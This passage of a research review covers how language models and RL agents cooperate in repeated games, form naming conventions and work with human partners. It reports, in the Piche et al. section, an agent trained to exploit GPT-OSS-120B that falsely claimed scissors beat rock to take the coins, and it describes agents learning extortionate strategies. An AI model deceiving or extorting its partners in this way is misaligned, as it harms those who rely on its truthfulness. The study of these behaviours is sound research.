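The researchers then had 195 people play both games with GPT-4, with or without this extra step. With the step, people coordinated more often and scored higher in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores did not change significantly. Unlike people, GPT-4 behaved much the same whatever the chance of another round. It also did not change its play in the last round.

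Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 of them in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Overall cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 71.5%, but the larger models played only against fixed programs, while the smaller ones also played each other. Because their opponents differed, it is safer to compare how the models respond to a partner's last move than to compare their overall rates.

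| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first four play something like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 but never in the last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini's behaviour is consistent with cooperating for the sake of future rounds. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not apply backward induction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

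Whether a model's cooperation counts as rational depends partly on what it has been told about when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 in a game where models could exchange messages. An early version of the paper treated this as a departure from rational play, because backward induction predicts defection. A correction notes that the models had not been told how long the game would last, in which case conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium.

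Some models ignore the future even when they reason at length. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play 30-round games with programs that were either generous or extortionate. An extortionate partner cooperates just often enough that the other player earns the most by cooperating, but keeps the larger share of the gains. One reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, assumed its partner would cooperate with probability $p$ and calculated that cooperating would earn $3p$ points and defecting $5p + (1-p) = 4p + 1$, which is always more.

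The arithmetic is correct for one round, but it treats $p$ as fixed, and the partner's future cooperation depends on what the model does now. When Jung and colleagues reminded the model that the best move in one round may not lead to the highest total, it became better at telling partners apart. The difference between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Two models without this kind of reasoning, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, cooperated about as much with extortionate partners as with generous ones. The reminder did not help when the researchers tried it on such a model.

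Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile: showing players a partner's record with other people, letting them delegate their move to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. For example, if Ann and Ben agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 3 points, the defector ends up with 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other player does. Without any such arrangement, six recent models consistently defected in single-round games. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at producing cooperation, while cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied.

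### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning builds in Qwen's mistake of treating its partner's behaviour as fixed. Each agent adjusts its policy to get more reward given the partner's current behaviour. If that partner doesn't yet retaliate reliably, defecting a little more often increases the agent's reward. Both agents learn to defect more, and they end up in mutual defection, where neither gains by cooperating alone.

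Researchers had seen this in small neural networks since the 1990s. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether language models would avoid it, since they have already absorbed human norms of cooperation. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three games of ten rounds each:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the options labelled A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it.
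- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item to keep, and if they ask for too many, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which they divide ten coins. Each player holds a private card: rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning card and 1 point each to the other. Both send a message before making their requests, and the game reveals the cards afterwards.

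Every model learned to play greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them initially scored above the mutual-defection payoff but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other truthfully which card they held but still asked for all the coins.

In Trust-and-Split, two players who always ask for everything earn just over half the points they could. If the player who values the coins more gets all ten, they earn 100 points and the other player earns none. The roles even out over time, so each player averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

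A simple remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' points. Agents trained in this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were helpless against greedy ones. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces the usual measure of how good an action was with

$A^1_t + \beta\gamma \, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$

Here $A^1_t$ is the advantage of the agent's action in round $t$, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than average. $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage in the same round. The sum is over the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most. The number β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor.

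Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the game has gone well for the agent so far and the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes cooperating more likely. If the game has gone badly and the sum is −2, the total is −4, so training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to cooperate when the game has gone well for it and to stop when it hasn't.

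The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen2.5-7B, over eight training runs.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
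| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents score somewhat lower in cooperation but lose little to a greedy partner. The 41.6 is an average over six runs that learned to cooperate and two that stayed greedy. Like the Bayesian Reciprocator, these agents take some advantage of partners who cooperate unconditionally. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

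Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed partner. The agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, while the one trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, learned to cheat. In some games it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and asked for the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this.

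During training, the remedy updates each agent using its partner's advantages. Competing companies might not want to share these, although the finished agent doesn't need them. When the researchers tried the remedy on a different model, Olmo 3, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text.

### Cooperation through mutual pressure

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without changing the reward or giving an agent access to its partner's reward. They trained small recurrent networks to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each network played half its games with another learning network and half with fixed strategies, and received no input identifying which kind of partner it had. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities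 of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

Networks trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one separately.

A network that meets many different fixed strategies has to work out during the game which one it faces. Networks trained only with such strategies learned to do this in context and settled on the best response within a single game.

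**Extortion.** A player who adapts can be manipulated. The researchers froze one of these adaptive networks and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to make cooperation the frozen network's best response, while defecting often enough to score more points than it did.

**Mutual shaping.** They then paired two extortionate networks and continued training. Each network's play pushed the other towards cooperation, and because both still adapted during the game, they became more cooperative as it went on. Training reinforced this change, and the pair moved from extortion to mutual cooperation. Some pairs trained with one of the two algorithms later fell back into mutual defection.

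When networks play both fixed strategies and each other from the start, all three pressures act at once. In two ablations, the networks ended in mutual defection instead. In the first, the researchers told each network at the start of a game whether its partner was another learner and, if not, which fixed strategy the partner used. In the second, the networks played only with other learners. In both cases the networks no longer needed to identify a partner from its behaviour, so they did not develop the adaptability that makes them open to influence. The soup-making agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues likewise modelled their partners only when it affected what they should do.

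The second ablation resembles the ordinary training that made language models greedy, since those models also played only with themselves. Adding variety alone may not prevent greed. When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term from Advantage Alignment but still had the models play earlier versions of themselves, every run produced greedy models. Earlier versions of one model are probably much less varied than random strategies, though. Weis and colleagues suggest that their method should scale to large models, which already adapt in context and have trained on varied behaviour. This is still a conjecture, because they tested only one game and used networks far smaller than any language model.

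### Different reasons to cooperate

All these players may cooperate round after round, but they do so for different reasons and would stop under different conditions. A self-interested player using grim trigger cooperates because it would lose more in later rounds by defecting than it would gain now. If it can foresee the end of the game, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

The Bayesian Reciprocator compares payoffs in the current interaction and doesn't look ahead. It gives because it values the payoff of a partner it trusts, so it would also give in a last round. Repetition provides evidence about the partner within a game, and over generations it allows agents with such values to earn more than selfish ones.

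Piche and colleagues' agents learned reciprocity because the training rule favoured it. Weis and colleagues' agents had purely selfish rewards and learned to cooperate because their partners had become able to resist exploitation. Neither result required the agent to care about its partner or to represent the partner's motives explicitly. Weis and colleagues' agents did have to infer a partner's strategy, but a strategy consisting of five probabilities involves no beliefs or intentions.

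A shared reward removes the conflict that makes these reasons necessary. If Ann and Ben each receive the sum of their points in the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other does. Agents trained under these conditions have no reason to learn to retaliate, use reputation or judge whether another agent deserves trust, which is why greedy agents could exploit the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split.

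A shared reward also makes a partner's signals easier to interpret. In Hanabi, Ben could infer that his red card was playable because he knew that Ann wanted the team to score. If she gained from his mistakes, he would have to consider that her hint might be meant to mislead him. GPT-OSS-120B needed to allow for the same possibility when its partner told it that scissors beat rock.

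## Common ground and shared intentions in human cooperation

In a Dec-POMDP, the designer gives the agents a shared reward before they begin. People usually have to work out a common goal themselves. Several influential accounts of human cooperation start from what partners expect, know or intend together. These accounts offer a way to test Vaithilingam Sudhakar's claim that artificial agents can learn to collaborate as people do.

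### Conventions

In a 1969 book on conventions, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call didn't resume. Residents solved this by having the original caller call back. Lewis counts this as a convention because people follow it, expect each other to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do, and because the opposite rule would have worked equally well. These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

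A Dec-POMDP captures part of this definition. Both rules earn the same reward, and nobody gains by being the only one to depart from the established rule. But the model leaves out people's reasons for following the rule. A Hanabi agent may treat "green" as "play your newest card" only because self-play strengthened that habit. Someone from Oberlin who moved to a town with the opposite rule would soon change her behaviour. The agent keeps its habit with a new partner unless it has been trained to switch, as in ConventionPlay.

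### Twelve figures and six rounds

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied common ground, the information that people in a conversation believe they share. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two definitions. Philosophers sometimes mean the beliefs that two people actually hold in common. Cognitive scientists often mean one person's belief, which can be mistaken, about what both accept. The second definition involves theory of mind because it includes a belief about what the other person believes.

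In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observed common ground as it formed. Eight pairs of students sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as his. Each pair could talk as much as they liked and did the task six times, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes.

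One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", but by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". The table shows how typical this was.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
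| Figures for which the matcher asked for more detail | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the matcher added a detail and asked if it was right | 37% | 2% |

The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the pattern as a process of presentation and acceptance. The director offers a description, and the pair repair, extend or replace it until both accept it. In one case, the director described someone carrying an object that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round.

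On this account, partners try to minimise their combined effort. A director can offer a rough description and let the matcher correct it, which often takes less work than planning a perfect one. Repetition alone has a weaker effect. In earlier experiments, people shortened their descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder than when they spoke to a partner.

A Dec-POMDP can represent much of this. The shared reward can include a penalty for each word either partner uses, and questions and corrections can be actions. However, each agent has its own history, and the model does not mark which parts of it are common ground. In Hanabi, players can work this out fairly easily because they all see every hint. In conversation, two people can hear the same words and understand them differently. *Grounding in communication* (1991) gives the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" and means his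 feet. He and his listener have to make sure she has understood. Hanabi forbids the talk people use for this, so Ben cannot ask Ann whether she meant that his red card was playable.

*MINDCRAFT* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) tracked common ground in a game where players could talk. Pairs of people made materials in Minecraft, usually with each player knowing only part of the recipe. Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered questions about the task and each other. Players' answers about what their partner was making matched the partner's own answer about 12% of the time at the start of a game and over 60% by the end, after seven minutes on average. Throughout the game, they agreed about 80% of the time on which materials they had already made, which they could often see for themselves. When players disagreed about the current task, they had exchanged fewer messages beforehand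 than when they agreed. This fits Clark's account but doesn't prove that more talk would have prevented the disagreement.

### Shared intentions and joint goals

In the early 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman asked what makes an activity shared. Suppose Ann and Ben each intend to paint their house together, but Ann plans to paint it red and Ben plans to paint it blue. They have a common goal, but their plans clash. According to Bratman, they share an intention only if each intends that they paint the house together using compatible plans, and both know this. Their reasons can differ. Ann may want a nicer house, while Ben just enjoys painting.

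The Dec-POMDP is a model for finding policies that fit together. Its goal is fixed in advance, and a planner or training algorithm finds the policies. Ann and Ben have to agree on a paint colour and then treat the matter as decided instead of reopening it every morning, but the model has no step at which agents adopt a goal or commit to it. It also gives them identical rewards, even if they paint for different reasons. Unless the designer adds a reward term for how they work, the team earns the same reward if Ann locks Ben out and does all the painting herself.

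Partners also tend to feel bound to a joint activity. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert points out that if two people are on a walk together and one wanders off without a word, the other is entitled to object. Bratman traces such obligations to ordinary moral principles about the expectations people create in each other, while Gilbert thinks they are part of acting together. A Dec-POMDP has no equivalent of these obligations, so an agent that maximises reward continues only as long as continuing has a higher expected reward than stopping.

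The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that joint goals and roles set human cooperation apart from that of other apes. In a 2006 study, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult play cooperative games with chimpanzees and with children aged 18 to 24 months, then suddenly stop taking part. The children tried to get the adult to rejoin, but the chimpanzees never did. The comparison is limited because the study included only three chimpanzees and their partner was a human.

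In later work by Tomasello's group, children and chimpanzees both managed tasks that required two different roles. When they swapped roles, the children benefited from having played the other role, but the chimpanzees did not. The researchers suggest that children form a single plan that covers both roles. Self-play can produce something similar because the same network often plays every role.

Another of the group's experiments is harder to describe in terms of reward. Two children worked an apparatus together, and one got her prize first. Children aged three and a half usually kept going until their partner had a prize too, and they helped less readily if they had not been working together. Agents with a shared reward would also continue, because the team has more to gain, but attributing a shared reward to the children would assume the concern for the partner that the experiment was testing.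 It also would not explain why working together makes a child more willing to help.

### From one partner to a community

People know many conventions before they meet a partner, and they make new ones with that partner as they talk. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) explains both with one Bayesian model. A learner has beliefs about what words mean to each partner and more general beliefs about what they mean to people in the community. Experience with one partner changes beliefs about that partner quickly and beliefs about the community slowly.

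The model builds on an earlier theory in which a speaker chooses the description $u$ of an object $o$ with the highest, or nearly the highest, value of

$U(u; o) = (1 - w_C) \log L_0(o \mid u) - w_C \, c(u)$

Here $L_0(o \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener will pick the right object, $c(u)$ is the cost of the description, and $w_C$ sets how much the cost matters. The standard theory assumes that speaker and listener agree on what words mean. Hawkins and colleagues instead model a speaker who is uncertain about these meanings and reduces that uncertainty through interaction.

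In their example, people first call a figure "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and later just "martini". Here is a simplified calculation with invented numbers. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that "martini" is a natural name for the figure, in which case 90% of people would understand it. Otherwise only 10% would. The long description is understood 95% of the time, each word carries a penalty of 1, and $w_C$ is 0.05.

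| Earlier partners who understood "martini" | Chance that a stranger will | Value of "martini" | Value of long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | −1.68 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 82% | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 89% | −0.16 | −0.45 |

Once her first partner has understood the short name, Ann can keep using it with him. She goes back to the long description with her second partner, because one person's understanding is only weak evidence that others will understand the name. By the third partner, the short name is worth trying from the start.

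People seem to carry conventions over to new partners gradually. In an experiment that Hawkins and colleagues describe, speakers went back to longer descriptions when a new listener joined after six rounds, then shortened them again. In another, groups of eight people communicated by drawing and changed partners repeatedly. At first they treated each new partner as a stranger, but later their opening drawings increasingly resembled those they had settled on before. That study had only four groups, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger online experiment and report the same gradual transfer to strangers.

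This account is compatible with the Dec-POMDP, since it describes how an agent could estimate an unknown partner's policy. Ben started with fixed probabilities for each type of player Ann might be. The kind of learner Hawkins and colleagues describe would also revise those starting probabilities after playing with other people. Training rewards this only if it includes a series of different partners and lets the agent remember them.

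### Language models in the naming game

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested whether five models that can process images shorten their language as people do. Each model described the same four similar pictures to a listener over six rounds. None became more efficient without being told to, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on. These three behaved more like people only when the prompt told them to shorten their messages and reuse earlier words. GPT-4 did much better as a listener, following the shrinking descriptions in recorded human games and improving with practice almost as people do.

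Newer models still write long descriptions, but they can learn from the history of a game. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, which used GPT-5 as the model, partners took turns describing ten tangram figures, each of which came up five times. The matcher could only pick a figure, not ask questions, and both players then saw whether the choice was right.

| Pair | Correct, first time | Correct, fifth time | Words per description, fifth time |
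|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly and ended up more accurate than people, so they must have learned something from the earlier rounds. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* found no sign that GPT-5's wording depended on its partner. Both results can be true, because copies of one model may learn during the game which descriptions work and still arrive at much the same descriptions with any other copy. The models in that study also had less opportunity to develop names. A session ended whenever a model revealed the target's label, so model pairs referred to each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

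The mixed pairs had trouble partly because people and GPT-5 describe the figures differently. When two people played, 68% of the descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater". When two copies of GPT-5 played, 5% were analogies, and most descriptions included geometric detail. The researchers then told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them over time. Mixed pairs wrote messages as short as those of human pairs and became somewhat more accurate, but they still did worse than two people. The researchers suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names for them.

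In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let the partners talk freely, as Clark's students could. Over four rounds, directors described 12 baskets with no obvious names, and matchers put them in order. Human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% accuracy, while pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round.

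The models talked a lot about whether they had understood, but this often didn't help. As matchers, they repeated entire descriptions and asked for confirmation even when nothing was unclear. They also sometimes chose the wrong basket after an apparently successful correction. Some people with a model director tried asking questions and then gave up.

Some of these errors were failures to keep track of the task rather than failures of common ground. For example, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had turned off the model's extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly. When they turned it on for pairs of models, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%. The steep decline may therefore not apply to models that use extended reasoning, but the improvement is uncertain because they ran each of these versions at most twice.

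### Training models to be brief

Speaking takes time and effort, which gives people a reason to be brief, but a language model has no such reason unless its training supplies one. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 as the speaker in simulated games, with another model as the listener. The speaker wrote four descriptions of the same target, and the training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood over longer or failed ones.

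This procedure never compares a description with those from earlier rounds, so it does not directly reward shortening over time. But later in the game, the listener has seen what the speaker called each picture before and can identify it from a shorter description. The speaker therefore learns to shorten its descriptions as the game goes on.

The trained model's messages to human listeners became 41% shorter over a game with photographs and 29% shorter with tangrams, while the listeners became more accurate. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages became 7% longer over a game. Accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance when they rewarded only brevity and tested with a model as listener.

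Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught models from human examples instead. They took television scripts in which characters mention something again in fewer words, and trained models to prefer the shorter version for repeat mentions. In a word game, Gemma's messages then shrank from 42 to 31 characters over six rounds and Llama's from 48 to 42, while people's messages reached 17. Hua and colleagues point out that people shorten their messages to save effort, whereas their models only learned to imitate the pattern.

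The human figure also leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues excluded them because they had probably misunderstood the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues also found some human speakers who did not settle on short names. So people often, but not always, form conventions in these games.

### Do agents learn as people do?

The most obvious difference between people and agents trained by reinforcement learning is how many encounters they need to coordinate. Clark's students needed six rounds to settle on names, while Hanabi agents that adapt by adjusting their weights need thousands of games or more. Some machines also need few encounters. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 86% accuracy the second time they saw each figure, without any change to their weights. Like the students, the models started with a great deal of prior knowledge.

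Prior knowledge is less able to explain the differences in repair and transfer. People ask questions to find out what went wrong and stop when they no longer need to. Hanabi agents cannot ask questions, and GPT-5.2 asked them regardless of whether there was a problem. With a new partner, people return to fuller descriptions and then shorten them again, while self-play agents keep using their private code. Language models at least share a language with strangers, but when Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini or Claude, the pairs mostly did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. Training can improve transfer, since the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained with a simulated listener also worked well with people.

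Psychologists disagree about how much people reason about each other's minds in these games. Clark's account requires partners to track what they both believe. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, others think that simpler mechanisms may be enough, such as repeating recently heard or frequently used words. If they are right, the way people form conventions may be closer to learning from reward than Clark's account suggests.

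A defender of the Dec-POMDP can reply that a mathematical model can be useful without copying human psychology, because it can define a problem precisely and let researchers compare solutions. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) takes this position about a system that interprets people's descriptions of tangrams. The results of Vaduguru and colleagues support the reply, because rewarding success and brevity produced humanlike shortening without any examples of people doing it.

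This reply is a good defence of the model as a tool, but it does not support Vaithilingam Sudhakar's claim about how people learn. It is also limited when the partner is a person, because in the model the best policy depends on what the partner does. Two people did well together in the tangram game, as did two copies of GPT-5, but a person paired with GPT-5 did not. An agent that works with people may learn very differently from them, but it still has to predict how they will name things, when they will shorten a name and what they will do when confused.

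## Experiments with people as partners

Most of the agents described so far played with other programs. Experiments with human partners can show whether an agent's predictions help the team, and participants can say what the agent was like to work with.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People typically answered three questions alone, then nine more with a chatbot's help. Each person was randomly assigned either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The data cover 396 questions and 11,008 answers.

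Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Help from GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and help from Llama raised it by an estimated 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than people alone. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, which they could not have done just by copying its answers.

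Conversation may be part of the reason. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. They gained when the AI was right but did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation.

### Solo and collaborative ability

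To find out who benefits, Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The probability that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$P_{\text{alone}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}} \qquad P_{\text{with AI}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i-\beta_j-\gamma_j)}}$

where $\theta_i$ is solo ability, $\kappa_i$ is ability with AI, $\beta_j$ is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and $\gamma_j$ is the change in difficulty when AI is available.

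In an example with invented numbers, Ann and Ben both have a solo ability of 0, so each has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0. With AI, Ann's ability is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5. If $\gamma_j$ is 0, her chance rises to 82% and his to 62%. Testing them alone would not have revealed this difference.

The model predicted unseen answers clearly better with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI than with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 overall and 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was estimated most precisely. People who did well alone therefore tended to do well with AI, but the two abilities ranked people differently.

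People with low solo ability gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann write that AI narrowed the performance gap between the best and worst users by 59%. That figure is the fall in variance, from 1.39 to 0.58. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as ability, fell by about 35%. Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, because people who already answer nearly everything correctly have little room to improve.

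### Scoring theory of mind from prompts

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that theory of mind explains part of the difference in collaborative ability, as it does in human teams. They had language models rate each person's prompts for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and could do, and adapting the request accordingly. One such sign would be a user telling the model that it cannot see a diagram, then describing the diagram.

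The rating models agreed closely with one another, but the human raters who scored 120 of the conversations as a check did not. A single human rater's reliability was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The models' ratings matched the combined human ratings moderately well, at 0.42 to 0.59 depending on the measure. The score is therefore consistent, but it is less certain that it captures theory of mind.

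People with higher theory-of-mind scores did better with AI. When they worked alone, the association was 0.40 on the scale of the formulas above (95% credible interval −0.16 to 0.99), so it could be zero. The association was 0.65 larger when they worked with AI (interval 0.02 to 1.26). This second interval barely excludes zero, so the evidence for a difference is fairly weak on this measure, though a narrower definition of theory of mind gave a stronger result. The score correlated at 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability does not predict, which leaves most of that part unexplained.

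The score also predicted how good the AI's replies were, while solo ability did not. Across questions, the same person tended to get a better reply when their prompt showed more perspective-taking than usual. A stable trait, such as years of experience with chatbots, cannot explain that pattern.

However, the score and the reply both depend on the same prompt. A clear, well-specified prompt may get a better reply even if the writer never thought about the AI's knowledge. When Riedl and Weidmann controlled for prompt length, spelling, reading level and other factors, the association became stronger. They still caution that their study is observational and cannot establish that theory of mind caused the improvement.

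### Do the models adapt to people?

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that in these conversations the person adapts to the AI but not the reverse. They reason that if both sides modelled each other, some people and models should do better together on particular questions than the person's ability and the question's difficulty predict. The study found no reliable sign of this.

This is indirect evidence, because Riedl and Weidmann did not measure whether the models changed their behaviour for different users. A model that adapted equally well to everyone would raise all the scores, and the analysis would treat the increase as an ordinary benefit of using AI. If the model adapted especially well to some people on every question, the analysis would give those people higher estimates of collaborative ability. Each person also worked with only one model, so the data cannot show whether some people work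 better with one model than with another.

The statistical test could reliably detect differences in how people benefit from AI on easier and harder questions only if those differences were larger than about 16% of the ordinary variation in benefit. With nine short questions per person, a model had little opportunity to learn about its user. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

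Another result suggests that more accurate advice would not be enough. People working with GPT-4o sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one, and in most of these cases the model's advice had been correct.

### Giving the AI a model of its partner

Researchers have also built agents that explicitly infer what a person is doing. In an early experiment, *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) had people make soup in a game based on Overcooked. One agent planned its own work and ignored its partner's intentions. The other used Bayes' rule to infer, from the partner's last move, which job the partner had chosen. If the agent had chosen the same job but the partner was closer, the agent switched to another.

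Of the 111 participants, 27 played with the first agent, 28 with the second, and 56 in pairs with each other. Partners could not communicate. Teams with the second agent scored about 122 points more per kitchen than teams with the first, in a game where a dish served immediately earned 150. The second agent's advantage was only 27 to 61 points when the partners were programs. Pairs of people scored highest. Lim and colleagues point out that the second agent's rule amounts to leaving a job to whoever is closer, so a very simple inference was enough to stop two cooks from going for the same onion.

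Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a richer partner model in a game set in a burger kitchen. They built two versions of an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. In one, the language model regularly wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for urgent orders, and the agent used it to plan. The other lacked this step. Each of the 68 people in the analysis played three games with each version. Zhang and colleagues also varied who could send messages, and compared each person's best scores.

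| Who could send messages | Without partner model | With partner model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The partner model made no significant difference to the scores. However, people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had a partner model, even though they did not know which version was which. The effect was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Many said they judged the agent's understanding by whether its actions complemented theirs, for example whether it avoided repeating a job they had already started.

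Being able to send messages did not improve these teams' scores, which were lowest when both sides could do so. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. People said writing took time away from cooking and that they had trouble paying attention to the agent's messages. In a fast task where both partners can see each other, they may get enough information from each other's actions.

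Differences in agent design may explain why Lim and colleagues found a gain in performance and Zhang and colleagues did not. In Lim's soup kitchen, the simpler agent ignored what its partner was about to do. In Zhang's burger kitchen, even the agent without a partner model received the record of the person's actions. Zhang's partner model also updated only every 75 steps in a 500-step game, which is slow for a kitchen where orders expire.

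A preliminary test with a fixed program as partner had looked more promising. The agent averaged 136 points with the partner model and 115.5 without. But each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the partner model is wrong

Simulations were more clearly misleading in the rescue game from *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025). A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Whether they rescue more people by going together or by splitting up depends on the fire and the number of victims. One agent learned only from the results of its own choices. A second agent assumed its partner learned this way, predicted the partner's choice and picked the room that best fitted it.

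In simulations, pairs with one agent of each kind did best. But with 194 people as partners, the second agent had no advantage. Its teams scored 0.64 and the first agent's teams scored 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. An ideal partner would have raised the score to 0.86.

Seow and colleagues traced the failure to poor predictions. The second agent's model of its partner matched people's choices at most 65% of the time, even at the end of the experiment. When they later adjusted the model to each person's choices, it matched them 80% of the time after about 15 of the 90 rounds. Further simulations with the adjusted models recovered some of the advantage. However, participants could not adapt to their partner because they could not see what it chose.

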